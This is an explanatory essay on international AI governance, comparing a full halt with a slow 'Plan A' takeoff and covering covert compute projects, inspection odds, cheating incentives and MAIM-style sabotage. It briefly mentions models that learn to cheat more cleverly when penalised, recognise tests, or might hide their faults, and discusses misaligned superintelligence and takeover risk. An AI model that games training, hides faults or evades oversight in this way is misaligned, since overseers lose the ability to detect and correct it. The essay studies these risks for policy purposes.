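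The human brain is the main reason to take this seriously. A common but very uncertain estimate of its computing speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the rated speed of one H100. Eighteen years at that speed is 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child could therefore reach adult ability within the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen H100s could train it in under three years. Some estimates of the brain's speed are a hundred times higher or lower, and a baby also starts with whatever evolution has built in. The arithmetic suggests that much better learning methods are possible. It doesn't show how soon anyone will find one, and people have been trying to copy the brain's methods since the 1950s.

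If Byrnes is right, the AI Futures Project's recommendation to make all AI research public looks reckless. One critic of the plan would rather give researchers security clearances and make it a serious crime to pass on what they know. He points out that the transformer spread because Google published it.

The plan's writers reply that they try to slow this kind of progress by relying mostly on larger training runs. Regulators would also steer companies towards advances that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks or software written for particular chips. If companies must publish their discoveries, they have less to gain from looking for them. The writers concede that a new kind of algorithm would immediately reach any secret project and nobody could take it back. Daniel Kokotajlo adds that limits on what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public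 to judge the risks, though he is open to a stricter version if governments want one and can reduce the harm it does.

Secrecy also offers less protection when two rival governments share the secret. Suppose American and Chinese officials are posted in each other's laboratories and both learn of an algorithm that can produce superintelligence on a few hundred chips. Either government could run it without the other knowing. The deal would then last only if both feared the result enough to hold back even while suspecting that the other had not.

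Publication seems the better policy if discoveries come in small steps that mostly benefit whoever has the most compute, because the declared companies would then stay ahead. If a single discovery could remove the need for large data centres, a research ban would at least delay it, though neither policy would help much for long once someone had made it.

### Plan A's model of a covert project

A covert project would first need chips, which could be ones its government never declared or ones bought from smugglers. There is evidence of smuggling. According to Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says* (2026), America's Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that China appeared to have obtained advanced AI chips despite export controls. He was relying on allegations in a criminal case and didn't say how many chips were involved, so we can't use his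 remark to estimate the size of a secret stockpile. China also had no duty to help enforce American export controls, whereas it would have a duty to help enforce a treaty it had signed.

In the scenario branch where China runs a covert project, the project has around 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the AI Futures Project's median estimate of what China could hide. The world has roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. Half a million H100s would cost about $16 billion at 2025 prices and draw 350 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but the project would still need a large industrial site or several smaller ones.

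The project would then have to do its research with much less compute than its legal competitors. Larsen gives the team's best guess that an intelligence explosion goes six times slower with a tenth of the compute (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times). Suppose the leading legal company has 20 million H100-equivalents for its research, and the same rule holds for each further tenfold reduction. The table shows how long a secret project would need to do what that company could do in one year without restrictions.

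| Hidden H100-equivalents | Compute compared with the leading company | Time to make one year's progress | Range from the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1/40 | 18 years | 7 to 28 years |
| 1.5 million | 1/13 | 7½ years | 4 to 10 years |
| 2.8 million | 1/7 | 4½ years | 3 to 6 years |

The middle row uses the median estimate, and the bottom row uses its upper end, 1.4% of the world's compute. The scenario's own covert project apparently reaches superintelligence in about 2044, four years after the declared companies. One reader found this baffling, since the project needs more than a decade to do perhaps a year of work while every company in the world publishes its research. The writers answered that progress depends heavily on compute, and that relying on larger training runs leaves less to leak.

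A secret project could skip years of work by stealing the weights of a leading model, or skip some of that work by training its own model on a leading model's answers. In the scenario, governments become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent the theft of weights. Larsen says the date isn't essential, since governments could stay paused for longer, but the plan needs them to agree eventually on whether theft is preventable. He also wants better ways of estimating how much a secret project could learn from a model's answers.

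He says that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. A secret project would also be much more dangerous if the deal began after AI had started to automate AI research, because the project could take those AI systems with it.

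A slow secret project is a greater threat during a halt than during a controlled takeoff, because nobody else is making progress. Kokotajlo imagines a world that has dismantled its chip industry and is still arguing in 2040 about how to restart AI. In this scenario, a hidden group with 100,000 chips has made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. Under Plan A, the same group would be far behind dozens of legal companies. Their lead would protect other countries from military defeat, but it would protect them from a misaligned superintelligence only if their own AI systems could contain it.

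### How the chance of detection adds up

A slow project also gives investigators more time to find it. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year, and the years are independent, they have a 67% chance of finding it within five years (1 − 0.8⁵) and an 89% chance within ten.

A project's chances of discovery in different years are probably not independent. Whatever hides it in the first year, such as a good cover story or a loyal staff, will probably still be hiding it in the fifth. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, with a 38% chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 2% chance. The average in the first year is still 20%, but investigators would find only 50% of the projects within five years and 59% within ten. After five years, they would have found most of the careless projects, and a surviving project would have only about a 5% chance of discovery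 in the sixth.

Investigators could also get better over time. The AI Futures Project expects new technology, including reliable lie detectors, to make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Without that technology, the group thinks somebody would very probably still find a project of that size, but it is less sure. Nobody has built a lie detector that works well enough for this, so designing a treaty around one would be unwise.

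The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. A government with an independent source of information could catch a project whose cover story had fooled inspectors. But it might also be certain of a violation and unable to prove it, because sharing the evidence would reveal how the government obtained it.

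### Soviet germs and Iraqi uranium

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, and a country that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

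In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government didn't believe them, but some Western scientists found the story plausible, and the argument went on for over a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, was the first senior insider to settle the matter, after he defected to Britain in 1989. The new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, didn't admit until 1992 that the biological weapons programme had existed.

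That record is a reason to doubt that informants could be the main way of detecting secret projects. If the programme had an average of 20,000 staff in the fifteen years before Pasechnik left, it produced one senior defector in 300,000 person-years. At that rate, a covert AI project with 1,000 people would have about a 3% chance of producing one in ten years. A single defection is a very shaky basis for an estimate, and the Soviet Union's closed borders and formidable secret police made defection harder. But the governments most able to run a secret AI project might have some of the same advantages.

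Nuclear inspectors have done better, though mainly at sites they knew about. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found nothing wrong with the material there. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a complex they had been visiting. In 1992 they analysed samples from a declared site in North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives its inspectors much wider access in countries that accept it.

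These cases are a good argument for having inspectors and for letting them go beyond the declared sites. But inspectors might still have missed the Soviet programme, since a vaccine factory and a germ-weapons factory can use much the same equipment. A large covert AI project is in one respect easier to find than a nuclear or biological weapons programme, because it needs so much power, but a data centre leaves nothing equivalent to the traces of plutonium in North Korea's samples. Small-scale AI research is closer to the biological case, and probably harder to detect.

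They also include only programmes that eventually came to light, so they can't be used to estimate how often secrecy succeeds. The Soviet veto is a more direct warning for Scher and colleagues, whose draft gives the United States and China a similar veto over short-notice inspections.

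## The arguments for halting and for proceeding slowly

People who want a halt and people who want a controlled takeoff both think the present race is too dangerous, and many supporters of a controlled takeoff would gladly accept a halt if they believed it could last. The two groups disagree mostly about what governments could make work and what would happen if the arrangement broke down.

### Is a halt simpler?

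Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, made the practical case for a halt in 2025. He kept hearing people dismiss a halt as impossible while recommending a controlled takeoff, and he suspected that they were picturing a controlled takeoff that wouldn't really work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both plans begin by gathering the world's AI chips in places that inspectors can monitor. This is so hard that governments willing to do it would probably be willing to do more.
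2. A rule that everyone stops is easier to agree on and check than a judgement about which training runs are safe.
3. A body that makes such judgements has many moving parts, and companies or officials may turn it to their own purposes.
4. Either plan, properly enforced, would remove the commercial pressure to hurry, which is much of what Arnold wants from both.

He concludes that a successful controlled takeoff is no easier to achieve than a halt, though he would much prefer either to the race.

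Arnold is right that the plans share a very difficult first step, but a halt needs it done more thoroughly. A secret project using hidden chips might be years behind under Plan A, yet the same chips could break a halt's compute limit within an hour. Whether governments take the first step may also depend on what comes after it. Plan A offers them years of rapid growth in return for letting rivals inspect their chips, while a halt offers mainly safety.

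In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan that has no serious way of approving further development. He admits that this isn't obvious, because "shut it all down" is a simpler demand and may be closer to what many of its supporters want. Plan A would automate most paid work, which could make voters less willing to support it than a shutdown.

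The second premise holds up better, at least at the start. A complete stop is a natural thing for rivals to agree on, since they don't have to negotiate how far to go. Putting a halt into practice still takes detailed rules. Scher and colleagues need fifteen articles, several compute thresholds and a system for classifying research, and Arnold accepts that any ban on research would produce arguments about what counts. But an inspector who finds a very large training run during a halt knows that somebody has broken the rules. Under a controlled takeoff, an inspector can also check whether a run is within the current limit. It is harder to decide whether to raise that limit, and a halt postpones this decision until the halt ends.

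Carlsmith gives a reason to put it off. Inside one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that keeps them secret from competitors. No regulator is neutral enough to do this between the United States and China. If an American company had to explain a new system to an international body, the US government would assume that China would soon have the details. A secret project could then use them too, which would shorten the time the agreement could safely last. Plan A avoids the leak by publishing the research, but the leading country would have to give up its lead in methods. Carlsmith expects that country's national security officials to find this very hard to accept.

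Arnold's worry about capture is reasonable. Permission to build the next level of AI could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so companies would have an enormous incentive to influence whoever grants it. A halt would leave officials with fewer permissions to grant, though Scher and colleagues would still let them approve medium-sized runs and make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. A halt could also benefit the owners of the best existing models, who could keep selling them while nobody was allowed to build a better one.

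The fourth premise probably favours the halt more than Arnold says. He worries that researchers who find ambiguous signs of danger just as a competitor is about to release its next product will find it extremely convenient to dismiss them. A third party that controlled the chips could make that decision instead. But under a controlled takeoff, companies would still profit from every rise in the limit, so some of the pressure to build quickly would become pressure to persuade the authority to raise it. Under a halt, companies would have little to lobby for until somebody proposed ending the halt.

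Arnold's argument is therefore strongest for the first few years. A halt is easier to police, and it lets governments postpone a judgement they aren't yet equipped to make, though they will eventually have to make it if the halt succeeds.

### How a halt might end

Supporters of a controlled takeoff mostly worry that a halt would end before anyone was ready. An election could bring in a president who thought the danger was exaggerated, or a shift in military power could make one side regret the deal. People who have run war games of such agreements report that the agreements often break down. This is weak evidence, because the players know that nothing real is at stake, but thirty years is a long time for any treaty between rivals to last.

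If the halt collapsed, companies would race through the dangerous stage of development. Suppose that, without restrictions, AI would take one year to go from automating its own research to superintelligence. A ten-year halt just before that year would give researchers ten years with weaker systems, then only one year with all the stronger ones. A controlled takeoff that spread the same progress over ten years would give them ten times as long with systems at each level of ability.

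Controlled takeoffs can collapse too. If this one broke down after six years, the remaining 40% of the progress would take less than five months. Researchers would have had six years of experience with increasingly capable systems, but they would be much closer to superintelligence when the race resumed, and companies would own far more chips.

Arnold answers that a halt doesn't prevent anyone from going slowly afterwards. If governments can choose how the halt ends, they can follow it with a controlled takeoff. This is a good reply to people who assume that a race must follow a halt, but it doesn't address a halt that ends because a government withdraws.

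Better methods could also let projects outside the halt catch up. Carlsmith calculates that if the leading companies stopped and methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found, a rogue project with a tenth of the companies' compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because fewer people would be working on it with fewer chips, though automated research could speed it up again. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could keep a halt effective for at least a few years and possibly much longer, but he is much more doubtful about decades.

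In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett divided past moratoria on technologies into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. His examples of the first kind included the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) and the 2014 pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous. If AI follows either pattern, a halt would tend to be too short to solve alignment or much longer than its supporters intended. But a handful of cases can't establish a rule, and none of these involved rival powers agreeing to a shared limit and inspections.

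Leaders may also refuse to sign a halt with no foreseeable end. Most heads of government are over fifty. One who believed that superintelligence could cure ageing might expect to die before a thirty-year halt ended, and she might accept a fairly high risk for everyone to avoid that. She could also easily persuade herself that alignment was nearly solved. But most people would be horrified by a 5% chance of destroying the world, even if they stood to benefit, and plenty of them have grandchildren. Many also think of living for centuries as science fiction, even if they take the danger from AI seriously. Nobody knows how leaders would weigh these things in private, so a plan that shows them regular progress may be safer than one that depends on their patience.

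A halt that only partly works could be worse than none. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists ways this might happen. People might halt too early, decide that it was pointless, and refuse to do it again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI research into the military, where fewer outsiders would see it. Badly written rules could slow useful products without reducing the real danger. Most of these would also be risks for a controlled takeoff, but an authority can try to reverse a premature step up, while a discredited halt may be hard to repeat.

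### Alignment research while AI stands still

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023) that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. She argued that researchers learn to align AI by trial and error, and that a pause would leave them little to learn from. GPT-4 was then the most capable model available, and she thought people could already align it pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory and toy experiments, which she thought achieved very little and misled a lot of people.

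Belrose also expected governments to pause software but not hardware. At the rate chips had been improving, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all that extra computing at once, and AI might suddenly become much more capable. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps like this, because they leave no time to notice a problem and fix it.

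She predicted that existing models would keep getting more powerful during a pause, because cheaper chips would let them generate many possible answers and check their own work. This part of her argument has held up, as models have since improved a great deal by reasoning for longer before they answer.

Her confidence in the methods of 2023 has held up poorly. She wrote that an AI could hardly trick its training, and that if it were secretly planning to kill someone, training would detect this and almost surely make it less likely to do so. Christiano described models that learned to cheat more cleverly when penalised. They show that correcting the behaviour people can see may leave the underlying problem in place, though they don't prove that training would miss a plan to kill.

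The same finding weakens her argument about research. A halt in 2026 would leave researchers with models that cheat, recognise tests and attempt long tasks by themselves, and they could probably study these models for years. The newer proposals also address her point about hardware. Scher and colleagues would restrict advances in chips too, so her warning now applies more to Plan A, under which the stock of chips keeps growing.

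The remaining argument is that today's models may not have the problems that matter most. Carlsmith therefore thinks any restraint should allow alignment research on real AI systems, especially research done by the systems themselves, because human researchers are too few and too slow. Others would use the time to make people more intelligent, but he expects that to take well over a decade, even with AI's help.

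Supporters of a halt reply that an AI able to do the difficult parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust. Arnold accepts that AI might help, but he thinks some of the work needs careful reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, and that leading companies are too quick to dismiss anything they can't test. If he is right, more capable models would produce more experiments but not the ideas the field is missing.

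Research from before 2020 can't settle this for either side. Researchers then had weak models and few colleagues, so any failure of theirs is poor evidence of how thousands of people would do with the models of 2026. A halt that allowed research on existing models would be a fair test. If progress was good for three years and then stalled, governments would have a reason to permit one generation of more capable models. If researchers were still finding serious faults in the old models, raising the limit would be hard to justify.

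### What a year of delay costs

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.8%. Suppose aligned superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. On a crude count of present lives, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

That slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because the people who die during the delay would have had only a chance of being saved. If *d* is the share of people who die each year and *p* is the risk of extinction, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers that risk by about *d* × (1 − *p*). At a risk of 50%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.38 percentage points. The threshold halves if superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths.

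Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the break-even for delay further. Most people who die in a given year are old. If better medicine would have given each of them ten more years, while extinction would take forty years from the average person, the break-even drops to 0.008 × 10/40, or 0.2 percentage points. But if superintelligence could make old people young again, an eighty-year-old would lose as much by dying this year as a child would, and the break-even returns to about 0.8 points.

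Bostrom supposes that people have an average of 40 years left today, and that after a successful launch of superintelligence everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, building superintelligence now gives a higher life expectancy than never building it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97%. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

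Few people propose never building superintelligence, so his model of when to build it is more useful. The risk starts at *p*₀, and researchers remove a fixed share *g* of what remains each year. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model says to launch immediately.

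Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, and for short delays he is right. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the population a year. The 2.5% figure spreads each person's risk of death evenly over their remaining life, but most of that risk comes in old age. The figure becomes more realistic over several decades, as the people alive today grow old.

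The table applies the formula to both death rates and to humanity's future as a whole. In the last column, *m*₀ is the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Carlsmith puts this chance at roughly 0.1%, and the column assumes that aligned superintelligence would eliminate it.

| Risk if launched today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay, 2.5% die each year | Best delay, 0.75% die each year | Best delay for humanity's future |
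|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | none | none | 16 years |
| 5% | half | 7 months | 2½ years | 5 years |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20% | half | 2½ years | 4½ years | 7 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | half | 4 years | 5½ years | 8½ years |

For the longer delays, the correct death rate for people alive today is between the two. The choice of whom to count matters even more than the choice of death rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then by Bostrom's figures the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. Using the lower death rate reduces that threshold to 6%, and counting future generations reduces it to below 1%.

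Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future shouldn't wait for certainty, because other dangers add up in the meantime. Damon Binder compared the same two risks in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and was surprised how easily accepting a few per cent risk could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the model behind the last column, this happens if safety improves slowly. If researchers removed only 2% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch would be when the risk was still nearly 5%.

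Carlsmith similarly criticizes advocates who demand something like a proof of safety before lifting a halt. If another year of waiting reduced the risk from AI by less than it added in risk from pandemics and wars, holding out for the proof would make things worse. He still concludes that a wise and well-coordinated world would wait at least several years, because the early gains in safety would probably be much bigger than the harm from waiting.

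Bostrom adds several complications. Caring less about the far future usually lengthens the best delay, and expecting a better life after superintelligence shortens it. The most important complication for this dispute is that safety improves at different speeds over time. He assumes moderate progress until researchers have a system that could become superintelligent, very rapid progress for a few weeks or months while they study that system, fairly fast progress for perhaps another year, and a gradual slowdown after that. He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": the best plan is often to stop for a few months or years at the end. In some versions it is also best to go faster beforehand, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

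That conclusion depends heavily on the burst of progress he assumes. If the finished system hid its faults as well as some researchers fear, they might learn very little from a few months with it, and they would have rushed to the most dangerous point.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's whole analysis. Bostrom leaves out future generations, although much of his earlier work was about them, and he treats people as if they cared almost entirely about the length and quality of present lives. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

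Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In the preface to the online version, he explains that he set aside a similar analysis of how to minimise existential risk, and might never do it. One defence, made in the discussion under the paper, is that the interests of living people could be part of a more plausible view, even if they shouldn't be the whole of it. That seems fair, but it means a government can't work out from the paper how long to wait. The paper does establish that delay would do real harm, mostly to old and sick people.

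Waiting would do different amounts of harm under the two plans. On Plan A's plateau, AI systems as good as the best human experts would work on medicine, and every death they prevented would make further waiting less harmful. Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, because new treatments need long trials. A halt would also allow specialised AI for drug discovery, so the difference between the plans might be modest for the first few years and grow later. More capable AI could also make the wait more dangerous by helping people to design weapons.

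### A short halt first

These arguments are fairly compatible if the world stops briefly and then goes slowly. Plan A already begins this way, and several people who oppose a long halt would accept a short one to prepare. Arnold thinks the plans hardly differ until governments control the chips, and that governments could then choose between the plans with much better information. Bostrom can imagine the United States and China agreeing to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

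Governments could also adopt a short halt quickly. Arnold expects that frightening demonstrations of what AI can do will change what politicians will consider, and wants proposals ready for when that happens. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes a pause or slowdown as "pretty likely" after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its writer had supported a pause but had since become more wary of one. After a worse incident, leaders might agree within days that everyone should stop. They couldn't design a system of safety cases and joint approvals that quickly, but they could do so during the halt.

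The length of a halt would depend on its purpose. A six-month halt would end before secure remote monitoring was ready, so inspectors would still be relying on cameras and visits. Three years would be more realistic, and Carlsmith's estimate suggests that a compute limit could hold for that long. Bostrom argues for stopping when researchers have the most capable system to work with, and a halt at the start would do little to address that argument. The plan would need another long stop near the top of the capability range, which Plan A's plateau provides.

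Governments would have to lower the compute limit when the halt ended. If methods improved threefold a year during a two-year halt, the authority would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its old value to resume at the same level of capability. Chips would also have improved. At Belrose's rate, the same budget would buy about 1.7 times as much computing, so with both gains, a company free to spend as before would have the equivalent of nearly sixteen times as much compute. Restricting research during the halt would reduce that jump.

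The two sides would still have to decide what happens if Washington and Beijing can't agree on the next step by the time the halt is due to end. By refusing to negotiate, either government could restart the race if training resumes automatically, or make the halt permanent if it doesn't. A compromise would be to let training resume only up to the level of the best existing models and require both governments' consent for anything beyond it. Companies could then make cheaper and more reliable versions of what people already use, and a deadlock would leave the capability limit unchanged.

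## Whether states would join, and who would hold the power

Even if two governments both want an agreement, each has to worry that the other will sign it and keep building in secret. The temptation to cheat depends on what a government would gain, how likely it is to get caught, and how the others would respond.

### The temptation to cheat

Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth *C* to a government, cheating undetected is worth *G*, and getting caught costs *L*. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating is worth (1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L* on average. This is more than *C* when

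*d* < (*G* − *C*) / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* at 100, *L* at 50 and *C* at 20, the right-hand side is 80/150, or about 53%. A government does better by cheating if it thinks its chance of getting caught is lower than that.

| Change to the example | Cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|
| none | 53% |
| the penalty doubles to 100 | 40% |
| the value of complying doubles to 40 | 40% |
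| both double | 30% |
| the prize for cheating rises to 1,000 | 93% |

Inspectors and spies raise *d*, the chance of detecting a cheat, while penalties and shared benefits lower the chance of detection needed to deter one. Here, 20 extra points of benefit lower that threshold as much as 50 extra points of penalty, because a government that complies is sure to receive the benefit, while a cheat is penalized only if caught. Benefits lose some of this advantage if a secret cheat can collect its share while undetected. Adding *C* to the cheat's gain raises the threshold to 59%, and doubling the benefits then lowers it only to 53%.

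A government that expected superintelligence to settle every future conflict in its favour would be closest to the last row. But the value of cheating also depends on whether the government thinks it could control what it built. Suppose an aligned superintelligence is worth 300 and a misaligned one is worth −500. At a 25% chance of misalignment, cheating is worth 0.75 × 300 − 0.25 × 500, or 100, as in the first row. At 35% it is worth 20, the same as keeping the agreement, so the government gains nothing by cheating even if nobody is checking. Convincing a leader that the risk is 35% could therefore do more to prevent cheating than a large inspectorate, and a persuasive but mistaken safety case could do as much to encourage it.

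Suspicion that a rival will cheat makes this worse. Suppose a government loses 100 if it keeps its word while its rival cheats successfully. The next table leaves the gain from cheating at 100, although a government would probably gain less by racing a rival that was also cheating.

| Chance that the rival is cheating | Value of keeping the agreement | Cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
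|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 53% |
| 10% | 8 | 61% |
| 20% | −4 | 69% |
| 50% | −40 | 93% |

A government with a 60% chance of being caught if it cheated would keep the agreement if it trusted its rival completely, but would break it if it saw a one-in-ten chance that the rival was cheating. Two governments could both start out honest and still end up racing because each feared the other would go first.

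Inspections therefore also have to let a government that is complying prove it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says chip smuggling could prevent this. If smugglers have brought chips into China that even the Chinese government can't find, it can't show that they aren't being used in a covert project, and the deal may fail even though both sides want it. He says that, for this purpose, it matters less whether the US government knows where China's chips are than whether the Chinese government does. He would either enforce US export controls properly or repeal them.

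### What Washington and Beijing might want

Kokotajlo guesses that Chinese leaders don't currently take loss of control very seriously and think that time is on their side. If he is right, they have little reason to sign. He expects them to reconsider if they see more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they conclude that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives. *Introducing Plan A* points out that a country losing a race should welcome an enforced tie.

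The leader has the opposite incentive, and Kokotajlo thinks, without much confidence, that the United States is the less likely of the two to want a deal. He has two other arguments for American officials who doubt that AI could kill everyone. The first is that a president and a chief executive might fight over who commands an army of superintelligent machines, and the winner could become a dictator. Nuclear weapons never posed this danger because they are not much use in a domestic power struggle. The second is that countries about to lose all their power might start a war to keep it.

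Tom Davidson's essay on dry tinder, published by Forethought, gives those officials a reason to hesitate. In the AI Futures Project's figures, America has 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 under Plan A, America has 35% and China 20%, and China also has the algorithms from the published research. Davidson argues that if the deal collapsed and everyone kept their new chips, China would be much more likely to win the race than it is now. He fears that this could end with a single dictator ruling the world, though he thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

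The United States could also begin by itself. Kokotajlo wishes his team had depicted it regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same, because a government that has already made some sacrifices at home is more believable at a summit. One rule he suggests would make leading companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by a quarter to a half. He thinks China would catch up only a little, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones by copying published ideas, imitating finished models and, he assumes, spying.

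A domestic rule also has the advantage that a country can adopt it without trusting a foreign government. But it doesn't resolve the objection that China will eventually overtake a country that holds itself back, so it would probably provide only a few years in which to negotiate.

### Trade, chips and sabotage

Governments need ways to respond when someone is caught cheating. The mildest are economic: tariffs, sanctions, and refusing to sell chips or the machines that make them. Governments can raise and lower these gradually, which suits a disagreement over whether particular research is dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company developing AI systems that learn on the job, which might break existing alignment techniques. The Chinese regulator thinks this is fine, but the Americans disagree. He suggests the Americans could threaten tariffs or extra controls, or refuse to invite China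 to the next Olympics.

Trade restrictions are too slow to stop a government that expects to have superintelligence within months. They also hurt exporters in the country that imposes them, and those exporters lobby against them. Davidson notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

Sabotage is faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The saboteurs might recruit an insider, hack the data centre or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear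 standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

MAIM needs no treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it already describes the situation between the leading powers, because a large AI project is relatively easy to disrupt. Governments could make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which projects count as threatening, and stating how they would respond to each kind of provocation. They might also allow some inspections. Together, these measures would give them much of what a treaty is supposed to provide.

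Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* is that deterrence works only if everyone believes in it. Each government must think that at least one rival takes superintelligence seriously and would attack to prevent it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A nuclear test is also much easier to recognise than the last step before superintelligence, so a reluctant government could keep telling itself that the time to act hadn't come.

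Sabotage may not achieve much either. Developers keep backups, and attacks will get harder as they take security more seriously and AI systems do more of the work and the checking. If each successful attack delays a project by three months, its rivals would need four a year to stop its progress. That could buy time to negotiate, but it would be a poor policy to rely on for a decade.

Mowshowitz thinks firing missiles at many data centres would probably start a full-scale war, perhaps a nuclear one. He also notes that a successful strike doesn't always lead to escalation, and that countries have rarely launched preventive attacks even when it would have made strategic sense. He considers a real threat that nobody believes to be the more central failure. He still thinks it is important for governments to have the option to strike ready.

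A government might also attack by mistake. Suppose that in a given year one large data centre in a thousand is hosting a forbidden training run, and that warning signs appear at 95% of the sites with a run and 1% of the others. A site with the signs then has only about a 9% chance of hosting a run. If a second, independent check of the same accuracy is also positive, the chance rises to about 90%. So it is well worth waiting for the second check if the forbidden run won't finish first.

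### Mutual destruction of compute

Plan A's agreement lets each country sabotage the data centres its rival builds after the deal, which Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls a version of MAIM. It provides two ways to do this, in case one fails. The new chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from the rival country. The data centres also stand on foreign soil, where the rival can reach them. In the scenario, America builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. Kokotajlo isn't attached to these particular countries and thinks several would volunteer, since hosting the world's most valuable machines would give them money and influence.

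The purpose is to let a country stop its rival without attacking the rival's homeland. A Chinese missile strike on data centres outside Washington could easily start a world war. Chinese troops seizing a site in Mongolia, after its American staff had destroyed the chips, would be alarming but probably less likely to start one.

Davidson raises three problems: investigators might not notice a breach in time, the other side might not be able to destroy the chips in time, and it might choose not to. The first two get worse every year because the stock of compute keeps growing. It rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and about fourteen hours in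 2040. A cheat could also keep copying its latest weights and methods to a safe place, and so still be well ahead after losing its data centres.

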